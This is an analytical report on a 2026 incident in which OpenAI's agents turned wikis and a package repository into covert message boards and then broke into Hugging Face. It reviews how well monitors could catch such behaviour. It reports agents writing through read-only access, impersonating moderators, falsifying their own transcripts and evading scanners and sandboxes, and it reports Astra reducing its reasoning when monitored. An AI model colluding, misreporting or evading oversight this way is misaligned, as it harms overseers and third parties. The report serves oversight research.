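The agents were answering timed questions by searching the web, usually five in a row. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for a later question. The agents were meant to have read-only access to websites, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. They also impersonated the site's moderators. When one agent noticed on 19 June that the administrator was deleting pages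 in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's package repository | Public wikis |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 May | An agent asks for a missing file, and others find and add notes | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24–26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with shared information | Agents post lists of useful links on DSE wiki |
| 16–17 June | First confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of the repository | Activity jumps, and agents begin to message one another directly |
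| 21–22 June | – | Addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki, and the agents' edits stop abruptly |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control, and staff let the evaluation continue | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki |
| 4–6 July | The repository fails, and its replacement erases the messages | No edits after 2 July |
| 8–13 July | New board, then the attack on Hugging Face | – |

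Activity on the wiki developed much as it had in the repository. Agents first posted lists of links that would help with their tasks, and about three weeks later they began to address one another. Von Arx and colleagues think the two groups of agents were probably separate. If so, the habit of messaging one another does not depend on one badly configured repository. Related models or similar training could explain why both groups developed it at around the same time, but the wiki posts alone cannot confirm this. The posts do not include the agents' chains of thought, and Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were in training or being tested.

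The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents was strong but indirect at first. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters investigation, about half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But anyone can choose a username, and many companies rent the same cloud servers. The visits by OpenAI staff, and the agents' sudden halt the day after the first visit, make the connection more convincing, although the run could have ended then for another reason.

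### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI initially told Reuters that it could not respond properly to findings it had not seen. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, and disputed one outside expert's description of the activity as attempted hacking. The next day, 5 September, the company acknowledged that its agents had used "wiki sites" as message boards (LBC, *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the acknowledgement covered the German wiki.

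The plural in OpenAI's statement fits the other evidence. Von Arx and colleagues found that the agents had used several sites. They date the first attempted edit, on a site called Public Test Wiki, to 11 May, and records from another wiki, Fractal, helped them recover deleted posts. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had been making various kinds of unauthorised message boards since at least May. Agents made public offers of collaboration on GitHub during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which showed that the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models or to boards that agents keep secret.

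OpenAI's acknowledgement left out a good deal, and LBC reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited to discuss the incident. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters investigation, two sources said that OpenAI had known for weeks. Four others said that attempts to widen the internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the company has been able to check their claims.

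If the visits to the wiki came from OpenAI staff, people at the company had seen agents using improvised boards at least three times before the attack: in late May, on the wiki in June, and after the alert of 27 June. Each episode might have looked minor on its own, and nobody had put the employees' observations together. A monitor faces the same difficulty with many weak signals from separate agents.

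### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues made three two-day visits to OpenAI, which had originally planned only one. For the first two, they relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts from nearly every agent that had used the board. The investigators learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a report based on the first selection would have missed one of the most important findings.

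Even with this material, they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which the company had deactivated. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the material they read dated from 7 July or later. It covered seven questions about that incident and excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry. OpenAI chose 26 June as the starting date because agents first gained administrator control of the repository then. But agents had made nearly all of their edits to the German wiki by 22 June, four days before the scope began, so the scope left out the clearest evidence of a wider pattern. As Von Arx and colleagues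 point out, neither report of 26 August explicitly mentions the wiki. A reader of both could reasonably have concluded that the boards were confined to OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the arrangement has a weakness, because investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for their next invitation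 have a reason to be gentle with it.

OpenAI's report covers a longer period and includes far more about training, but the company was describing its own failure, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. The two reports also differ on small points. For instance, OpenAI counts 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials in the first discovery, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked.

### Explaining the boards

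Impossible tasks gave many agents a reason to look for help. The first notes in May came from agents that lacked a file they needed, and the unsolved ExploitGym tasks dominated the later board. Repairing broken tasks would therefore probably have prevented much of the activity, but not all of it. The agents on the German wiki had answers to share, so at least some of their questions were solvable, and time pressure seems to have been reason enough to look for help. Impossible tasks are also a better explanation for an agent's own cheating than for its helping others cheat.

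Training is a better explanation for why the agents helped each other. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes that this generalised to unofficial channels even when the tool was switched off. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, which hid a sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share. Training also sometimes rewarded agents for getting around a broken set-up, which made them more likely to do it again.

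These findings fit the theory that training for collaboration caused the boards, but they do not establish it. OpenAI reports the trend for one run and has not described a comparison with a similar model trained without the collaboration tool. Wijk and colleagues could not examine the question because it was outside their scope. The model was also trained for persistence, and an agent that keeps searching its surroundings is more likely to find other agents' notes, whether or not it has learned to cooperate.

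Weak isolation made the boards possible. Agents could not have left each other notes without a shared place to write, which supports the view that the problem is ordinary computer security. The incidents also show that isolation can be hard to achieve. When OpenAI rebuilt the repository, it removed the shared login from new jobs and restricted what agents could ask the repository to do. Agents then found that the minimal access needed to install a package was enough to leave a message. On the wiki, they wrote through access meant only for reading. Designers have to consider every lasting trace that a permitted action can leave, including the side effects of reading a page or fetching a file.

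Instructions also seem to affect how agents behave. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions used in its products. The tests did not measure whether agents would still use a message board, so they are better evidence about the attack than about the communication that preceded it.

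Agents had tried to break out of their environments before the message board existed, so communication did not create their willingness to cheat. Single agents also made several of the key discoveries in the attack, but the board spread each discovery to hundreds of other agents within hours and let them combine their work. OpenAI says that communication between agents is not inherently a problem, and the board also carried at least one effective veto. Still, the attack began with a few agents and would probably have stayed much smaller if the others had never read about it.

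A single agent with persistent memory could carry out the self-sacrificing tests without a second agent running at the same time. Although an agent cannot learn from a test that ends its own run, it could leave the result in a file for a later run of itself to read. These tests therefore may not be a failure unique to multi-agent systems, though they look like the best candidate for one.

In this incident, the agents got both memory and contact from the same folders, so removing the folders would have removed both. An experiment could separate them by repeating the tasks in a sealed environment with four groups of agents. The first group would get a board that deletes each message after a few minutes, which allows contact but leaves little lasting record. The second would get private notes that only later runs of the same task could read, which allows memory without contact between agents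 working on different tasks. The third would get both, and the fourth neither. If large joint projects appeared only in the group with both, this would be much better evidence that the combination matters than the incident provides.

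## Tests of monitoring methods

On 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, a security alert about real misbehaviour led OpenAI's staff to the agents' first message board. The staff let the evaluation continue, so the alert prevented nothing. A good test therefore needs to measure a monitor's recall (the share of bad behaviour it catches), how many false alarms it raises, and what people do after an alarm. False alarms matter because staff who receive too many stop taking alarms seriously. Few published tests cover all three measures.

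### Network traffic

Network monitors track which connections agents make, how much data they send and which logins they use, but not what they write. OpenAI ran no chain-of-thought monitor or tool-call reviewer on the evaluations that led to the attack, so its staff depended on security alerts based on this kind of data, three of which OpenAI describes.

| Date in 2026 | What raised the alarm | What staff found | What they did |
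|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network for open ports | The message board, and agents using the repository to reach other systems | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The repository's failure under heavy traffic | An administrator-level break-in | Took the repository offline and revoked the agents' logins |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving the repository's logins | Agents in control of a research cluster and, a day later, the link to Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

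The three alerts came late. The first came more than six weeks after an agent left the first note asking others for help, on 12 May, and the third came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Break-ins or heavy traffic, rather than the messages, triggered all three. The agents had permission to use the repository, so a message could look like an ordinary software request. Agents on the German wiki similarly wrote through a route meant for reading pages. A network monitor is likely to detect such a channel only when the volume becomes unusual or the agents do something more conspicuous.

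Still, this kind of monitor does not depend on agents writing down their plans honestly, or at all. OpenAI intends to add tripwires, which can be as simple as a fake password stored where no legitimate task would need it. Any use of the password would be strong evidence of misbehaviour, so a tripwire should cause few false alarms.

The agents shared a login to the repository, so the login did not show which agent had made a request. This made it harder to tell which agent had caused an alert.

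### Single tool calls

A tool-call reviewer is an approval checkpoint where a second model replaces the person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The agent works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. If it tries to go beyond these limits, for example by contacting a website, the harness sends the request to the reviewer. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it explains why, and the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After repeated refusals, the harness stops the run.

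Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how the reviewer works with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agents performed 9,280 of them within the sandbox and sent the other 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agents found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. Without the reviewer, people would have had to answer all 720 requests, and Trębacz and colleagues found that users tire of answering such requests. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had given Codex permission to run any command that began with the word "python".

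On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of harmful actions by an overeager agent, such as weakening a security setting. It refused 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

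The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, so it refused about 0.9%. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since users can approve things they do not understand. But if all of them were mistakes, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 requests the reviewer would correctly refuse about 90 dangerous ones and wrongly refuse about 900 harmless ones. Roughly ten in every eleven refusals would be false alarms. This is tolerable in Codex because the agent usually just looks for another route after a refusal, but it would be much less tolerable if each refusal paged an engineer.

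The reviewer does not examine most of an agent's actions. In the illustration, 93% of actions took place inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer examines only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders. Two agents with permission to edit the same folder could exchange messages there without review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless, and report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

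### Sequences of actions

Some plans look harmful only when several steps are read together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, the agent disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it. In another run, a user told the agent to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published them on GitHub.

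OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the run and alert the user. To test it, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

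OpenAI gives no figures for recall or false alarms. The low-severity label is also too mild for at least one case, in which the agent issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. The command happened to time out before it took effect. The agents did not always repeat their earlier behaviour, so some of the apparent improvement could come from differences between runs.

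The GitHub case also affected another agent's work, which a monitor reading only one agent's run could not have seen. OpenAI soon withdrew the agent's submission, but other people had already read it. Another company was testing an agent on the same problem, using Anthropic's Opus 4.7. That agent found the submission, used its method and credited it. The first agent's record ends with the publication, and the second's shows only ordinary research.

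A group of agents can also split a forbidden sequence of actions so that no agent performs more than one suspicious step. A monitor that reads each agent's run separately would then have much the same problem as one that reviews tool calls one at a time.

### Chains of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another model that reads an agent's written reasoning and looks for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. This reasoning can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) is more cautious, stating that chains of thought often correspond to a model's high-level reasoning but do not perfectly reflect its internal computations.

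Using the monitor in training can also remove the evidence it relies on. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that when developers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. Developers therefore can't eliminate misbehaviour simply by training a model until the monitor stops raising alarms.

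OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents provides the best available figure for the number of alarms. IT Brief UK reports that the system checked tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is around seven alerts a day, which a small team could investigate. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This does not establish the monitor's recall, because the employees and the monitor may both have missed other misbehaviour.

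In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because spotting misconduct in one run differs from operating an alarm system across millions of runs. The alert figures suggest that the number of alerts can be manageable for ordinary coding. Hacking evaluations are harder to monitor this way, because even an agent that follows the rules reasons about breaking into computers.

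### Testing monitors on a past incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. An agent first read private files on Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July. If that marks the breach, the alert would have come by about 04:40 on 10 July, at least nine days before OpenAI's actual alert on 19 July.

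This is plausible because the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. One called the board a "covert mailbox among agents" when it found it, and others wrote openly about deceiving the grader. However, the main board had opened at about 23:00 on 8 July, so the claim would be true even if the alert had come nearly 30 hours later. By then, agents had divided up the work and reached the internet.

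It is also unclear how well the same monitoring would have worked in May. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in many of its large training runs, and the first board formed during training. If OpenAI was monitoring the runs where the board formed, either the monitor missed the board or its alerts did not lead anyone to shut the board down.

OpenAI also ran its tool-call reviewer on some of the agents' past runs. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI does not say how many runs it used or how it chose them. The result also provides little evidence about monitoring the board, because agents could leave notes there with access they already had. A reviewer that examines only requests for extra permissions might have caught parts of the attack but missed the messages.

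Both claims are weak evidence, mainly because of hindsight. When OpenAI searched its earlier training runs, it used what the investigation had revealed to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. That is sensible for an investigation, but a monitor adjusted to find one attack will do well on that attack and may do much worse on the next one.

The false-alarm rate is also missing. It matters because a program that flagged every action would catch all of the dangerous ones. Suppose a company launches 30,000 agents and 1,200 of them misbehave. A monitor that flags 90% of these and 1% of the others would produce 1,080 correct alerts and 288 false ones, so most of its alerts would be correct. In a week when no agent misbehaves, the same monitor would produce 300 alerts, all of them false. OpenAI also says that the filters it uses for customers would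 have flagged the agents' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so those filters would presumably flag much of the permitted work too.

A replay also can't show how the agents or staff would have responded. An agent refused permission may give up or look for another route, and the July agents rarely gave up. The staff who received the June alert had found both the board and the agents' break-in attempts, so they didn't lack information.

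OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is still a long time for agents working at this speed. Within three hours of the main board's first message, 53 agents had joined it. OpenAI is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

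Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these claims. By agreement, Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how well the safeguards worked, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A better test would fix the monitor's settings first, then have outsiders apply it to a mixture of past runs without telling its developers which ones contained misbehaviour. The outsiders could then count both misses and false alarms.

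### The decline in readable reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring may fail on later models even if it worked well in July. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary that quotes the model's system card at length, describes tests with three kinds of monitor. One read only the chain of thought, one read only actions and outputs, and one read everything.

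When Astra was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote less reasoning while misbehaving, and so occasionally evaded the monitor that read only its reasoning. The monitors that read its actions were much harder to evade. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra a coding task and told it to carry out sabotage without being detected. Without step-by-step guidance, it rarely evaded any monitor except a version of the production system that counted only top-priority alerts. A monitor can therefore detect sabotage but rank it too low for anyone to act in time.

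Astra also has much more control over how it writes its reasoning. When its chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking hardly ever did (1.7%). A model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so. OpenAI stresses that its findings come mostly from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

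OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When the model had to solve hidden mathematics problems alongside its main task, the monitor that read everything always detected it. But OpenAI had told this monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, an advantage that real monitors rarely have. OpenAI concludes in its system card that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to the commentary, however, an agent can write down useful, innocent-looking facts without stating the aim they serve.

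Even if OpenAI is right, the limit is less reassuring for communication between agents. Breaking into Hugging Face took long chains of reasoning that a monitor could have read. Leaving a short note in a shared folder takes very little reasoning, so it could be one of the tasks that monitoring handles worst. These tests set one agent against a monitor and did not measure whether a group could communicate unnoticed.

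The accounts also disagree about how serious the decline is. The Stack quotes the system card as reporting significantly lower monitorability than Sol's, even when the monitor reads everything. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, says such monitors "still work reliably" in practice. Both claims could be true if recall has fallen from a very high level. But Korbak also says that chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute. UK AISI did not complete its tests of how well monitors work on Astra as an agent.

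The cause is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that lets the model do part of its reasoning without expressing it in words. OpenAI's researchers say they limited its use and attribute the decline to the model's greater intelligence. The commentary casts doubt on this explanation because the drop is larger than earlier trends would predict. Developers could stop using recurrent depth if it caused the decline. But if greater intelligence is the cause, chain-of-thought monitoring will probably get weaker with each new model, and owners will have to rely more on what agents do.

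### Messages and patterns of contact

A message monitor can read what agents send one another, or it can record only who contacts whom. The second kind builds a graph in which each agent is a point and a line runs from one agent to another whenever the second reads something the first has written. An unusual pattern, such as one agent suddenly reaching hundreds of others, raises an alarm. In 2025, Zhou, Wang and Yang proposed GUARDIAN, a safeguard that models collaboration between agents as a graph that changes over time (cited in *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation*, 2026).

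The OpenAI records show how hard it can be to read the messages themselves. The folder that served as the main board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these were board entries, and most were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had split up to share. Around 63,000 were individual messages. Many of the messages used abbreviated jargon that Wijk and colleagues found hard to interpret without a lot of context.

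An ordinary text search could identify nearly all the participants, but only after someone had discovered the board. The agents began each message with the same two letters so that others could find it. OpenAI searched the transcripts for those letters together with the folder's name and found 1,196 matches. To check how complete this collection was, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and concluded that it covered well over 95% of the relevant activity.

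A monitor can build a graph of which agents contact each other without understanding the agents' conventions. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, so the graph should have been empty, and the first link would have been grounds for an alarm. But a package repository can create misleading links. When one agent requests a package, the repository may store a copy and give it to hundreds of others, which would look like one agent sending a message to all of them. The monitor could ignore any stored item that matches a published package and flag the rest. This should work in principle, but it would have to be tested on a busy repository to see how many harmless items it flagged.

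A graph built only from files that agents deliberately saved would also omit some messages. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could leave text behind just by requesting pages with invented names, because the repository stored the names. A few agents exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main folder held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the repository, so watching that folder would have revealed most of it. But if the folder had been blocked, the agents might just have communicated elsewhere.

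A graph is less useful where agents are supposed to cooperate. An orchestrator normally contacts many sub-agents, and a false report from one of them may follow the same path as a true one. The graph can still help by showing which agents' weak warning signs to combine, as in the earlier example of 20 agents hidden among 1,000.

It can also identify an influential agent without showing that stopping that agent would help. Even while the main coordinator was active in July, about 90% of assignments came from other agents. Activity fell after several coordinators stopped on 12 July, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to the coordinators stopping.

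### Changes to memory

A memory monitor compares an agent's notes before and after each session. Before the agent uses a note, the monitor can flag a new permission, a changed instruction or text copied from an untrusted source. This could have caught the purchasing error that Cerruti and colleagues studied, in which a supplier's description became a permission to buy. The comparison would have shown the new permission, and a record of its source would have shown that nobody with authority had granted it.

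Without such a source record, the monitor has much less information to check against. In the experiments described earlier, the closest measure to a detection rate comes from models that looked for errors in their own structured notes and corrected only about 2% of them. A separate monitor with the original messages would have a better chance of finding errors, but that experiment did not test one.

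Looking for suspicious wording is also not enough. A monitor that flagged every overbroad note in Liang and colleagues' experiments would constantly interrupt the owner and still miss the narrower notes that caused almost as much harm.

Comparing files can also miss a change made elsewhere, such as one to the "constitution" on GitHub that Ash's memory only linked to. To catch it, the monitor would have had to follow the link and compare that document too.

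In the OpenAI case, a monitor limited to memory files would have found nothing, because the agents left their lasting notes in the repository. A monitor that treated every lasting write to a shared system as possible memory might have detected the habit before the notes became messages, but it would also have had to examine many ordinary files.

### Finding the responsible agent

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests three automated methods for attributing failures from logs. The researchers collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake in each log, and the researchers compared the methods' results with the human answers.

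The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. An owner who started undoing the damage at the identified step would start in the wrong place about six times out of seven. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were also not good enough for practical use. Those models are well out of date, so current ones may do considerably better.

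The test also assumes that each failure has one decisive step, which is doubtful for the Hugging Face attack. The agent that founded the board suggested looking for login credentials on 9 July. A second agent found them the next day and later worked out how to read private files. A third reproduced the method and published it on the board, and a fourth became able to run programs on Hugging Face's servers. Stopping any one of them might have delayed the attack, but hundreds of agents were pursuing the same goal, and another might soon have made the same discovery. Attribution in such a case is better understood as tracing a chain of contributions.

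Good records would make this analysis easier for any model. The transcripts from July gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the order of events. Agents also chose their own names on the board and sometimes posted under one another's names. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified records of what the agents had done.

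### The burden of reading

Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1.2 million board entries and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, or around 750,000 words, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of computing. This comes to roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the money went to analysing the board. At that rate, examining 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper because it can cover each run in one pass with a fixed set of questions, whereas an investigation returns to the same material repeatedly.

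Human attention remained a bottleneck even with this help. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. They made mistakes that the investigators were slow to notice, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made their account too charitable about the agents' deception, or exaggerated how well the agents had coordinated.

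Sol had taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them, although they did not catch it lying. Using another developer's model would reduce the risk of shared loyalties or blind spots, but OpenAI would have to give that model access to confidential records. Checking a random sample by hand would also help, if the investigators had time to read the surrounding context.

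### One agent or many

Several of these methods can run separately on each agent, which makes them easier to deploy, but some judgments require other agents' records.

| What the monitor reads | What one agent's records can reveal | What requires records from several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | A dangerous request | Permitted calls that together cause harm |
| Sequences of actions | A plan carried out by one agent | A plan divided among agents |
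| Chains of thought | An intention, or the discovery of a channel | How many agents are involved, and who influenced whom |
| Messages and contacts | One side of a conversation | The group and the route a message took |
| Changes to memory | A suspicious change to private notes | Copies of a bad note in other agents' memory |
| Network traffic | Unusual connections from one machine | The same pattern across many machines |

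Chain-of-thought monitoring is the most useful one-agent method for discovering an unknown channel. If one agent writes in its chain of thought that it found a shared mailbox, this can reveal that other agents are using it, even if the monitor has no access to them. The method works only as long as agents keep writing such things down.

Even readable reasoning can mislead a monitor that sees only one agent's side of an exchange. OpenAI describes an agent that decided it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, describing the message as authorisation. A monitor reading only the first agent's later reasoning would see that it believed it had permission. The monitor would need to know who sent the message to see that the permission was worthless.

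Connecting agents' records in this way requires an identity for each agent, consistent timestamps and someone with access to all the logs. OpenAI controlled every agent in the July evaluations and could have met all three requirements. When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation may hold only part of the record.

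## Proposed records, identities and rules for agents across organisations

Two firms whose agents trade with each other can combine their records only if they have agreed what to record, how to identify their agents and who may see the result. Researchers have been proposing ways to do this since at least 2024. Most proposals are still designs, although several use components that already work elsewhere on the internet.

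### What an organisation loses at each tier

In an August 2026 study, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | What the agents have in common | What an organisation can do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | Set permissions, keep logs, test the whole system and stop any agent | No formal power, though the volume of activity can overwhelm its reviewers |
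| Federated governance | Several organisations accept the same agreement and use shared infrastructure | Govern its own agents and rely on the agreement for the rest | The power to inspect or stop other members' agents, test the whole system alone, or reverse a deal without the other side |
| Open environment | No rules that bind everyone | Restrict its own agents and treat strangers as untrusted | A common issuer of identities, enforceable rules, and anyone who can halt the whole system |

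A flight from Sydney to Singapore is an example of the federated tier. It involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the same international framework.

An organisation's tier depends on where it lets its agents operate, not on how capable they are, and it can change without anyone intending it. A shop may build a service agent for human customers, then find that some customers send their own agents. OpenAI governed every agent in its evaluations, yet some reached Hugging Face over the open internet. The tier describes the controls somebody could apply, so it offers no protection if the agents can leave it.

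The tiers are an analytical framework, and Reid and colleagues present their controls as options that could work in principle. They also found from consultations with industry in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, so one could reasonably object that detailed rules are premature. They reply that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now than after many agents depend on something else.

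### One purchase and its records

Reid and colleagues give an example of a purchase that goes wrong without an attacker. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent in an online marketplace, and maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start. Suppose it then agrees to pay $14,000, and the supplier begins to ship.

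If both firms kept all the records that researchers have proposed, an investigator could find the following.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Both firms and the marketplace | Which agent placed the order, and which company answers for it | Whether the agent still had authority |
| Authority record | Buyer | Both limits and the time of the change | Whether the agent learned of the change |
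| Buyer's activity log | Buyer | That the agent checked its limit only at the start | What the supplier's agent understood |
| Supplier's activity log | Supplier | The offer it received and when shipping began | Why the buyer's agent exceeded its limit |
| Acknowledgement of terms | Both firms | The price, quantity and delivery date that both agents accepted | Whether the manager would have approved |
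| Memory history | Buyer | A note of the $20,000 limit, with its date and source | Whether the agent relied on that note |

Comparing the authority record with the buyer's activity log shows the cause. Both belong to the buyer, so the buyer can find its own mistake. The supplier has to trust the buyer's account unless the marketplace's rules allow an arbitrator to see both records.

### Identifying the agent and its owner

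*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent identifier as a mark on an agent's outputs that indicates whether an agent is involved and, if needed, which one. A designer has to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can see it and how specific it is. For example, a purchase might need an identifier even if a casual message does not. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" with information such as safety test results, past incidents, the tools the agent can use and the companies responsible for it.

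An identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) draws on the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Applied to the purchase, the process would work as follows:

1. The buyer proves its identity to a certificate authority, an organisation that other firms trust.
2. The authority issues a certificate that links the buyer's name to a public key.
3. The buyer's agent presents the certificate to the supplier and signs a fresh message with the matching private key.
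4. The supplier's software checks the signature and the authority's endorsement.

Someone who copied the certificate without the private key would fail at the third step.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that identifiers should distinguish between instances of an agent, which are running copies that each have their own user, history, tools and memory. The login that OpenAI's agents shared did not distinguish between instances. Chan and colleagues also propose "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company as a licence plate links a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's or company's name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

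Some of these measures are already in use. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks involved see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Mastercard can set the rules for its own payment network, but the open internet has no equivalent operator. The technical standards for decentralised identities are mature, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents.

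Dishonest owners could leave the identifier off their agents or obtain many identifiers. An agent with 50 identities could use 49 of them to write good reviews of the other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A marketplace could count only one review per owner, but it would first need to verify the owners. It could also refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which would give honest owners a reason to register. Web browsers put similar pressure on websites by warning users when a connection isn't secure. Chan, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that pressure on agent owners works only if enough marketplaces recognise the same identifiers.

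### Authority that shrinks and expires

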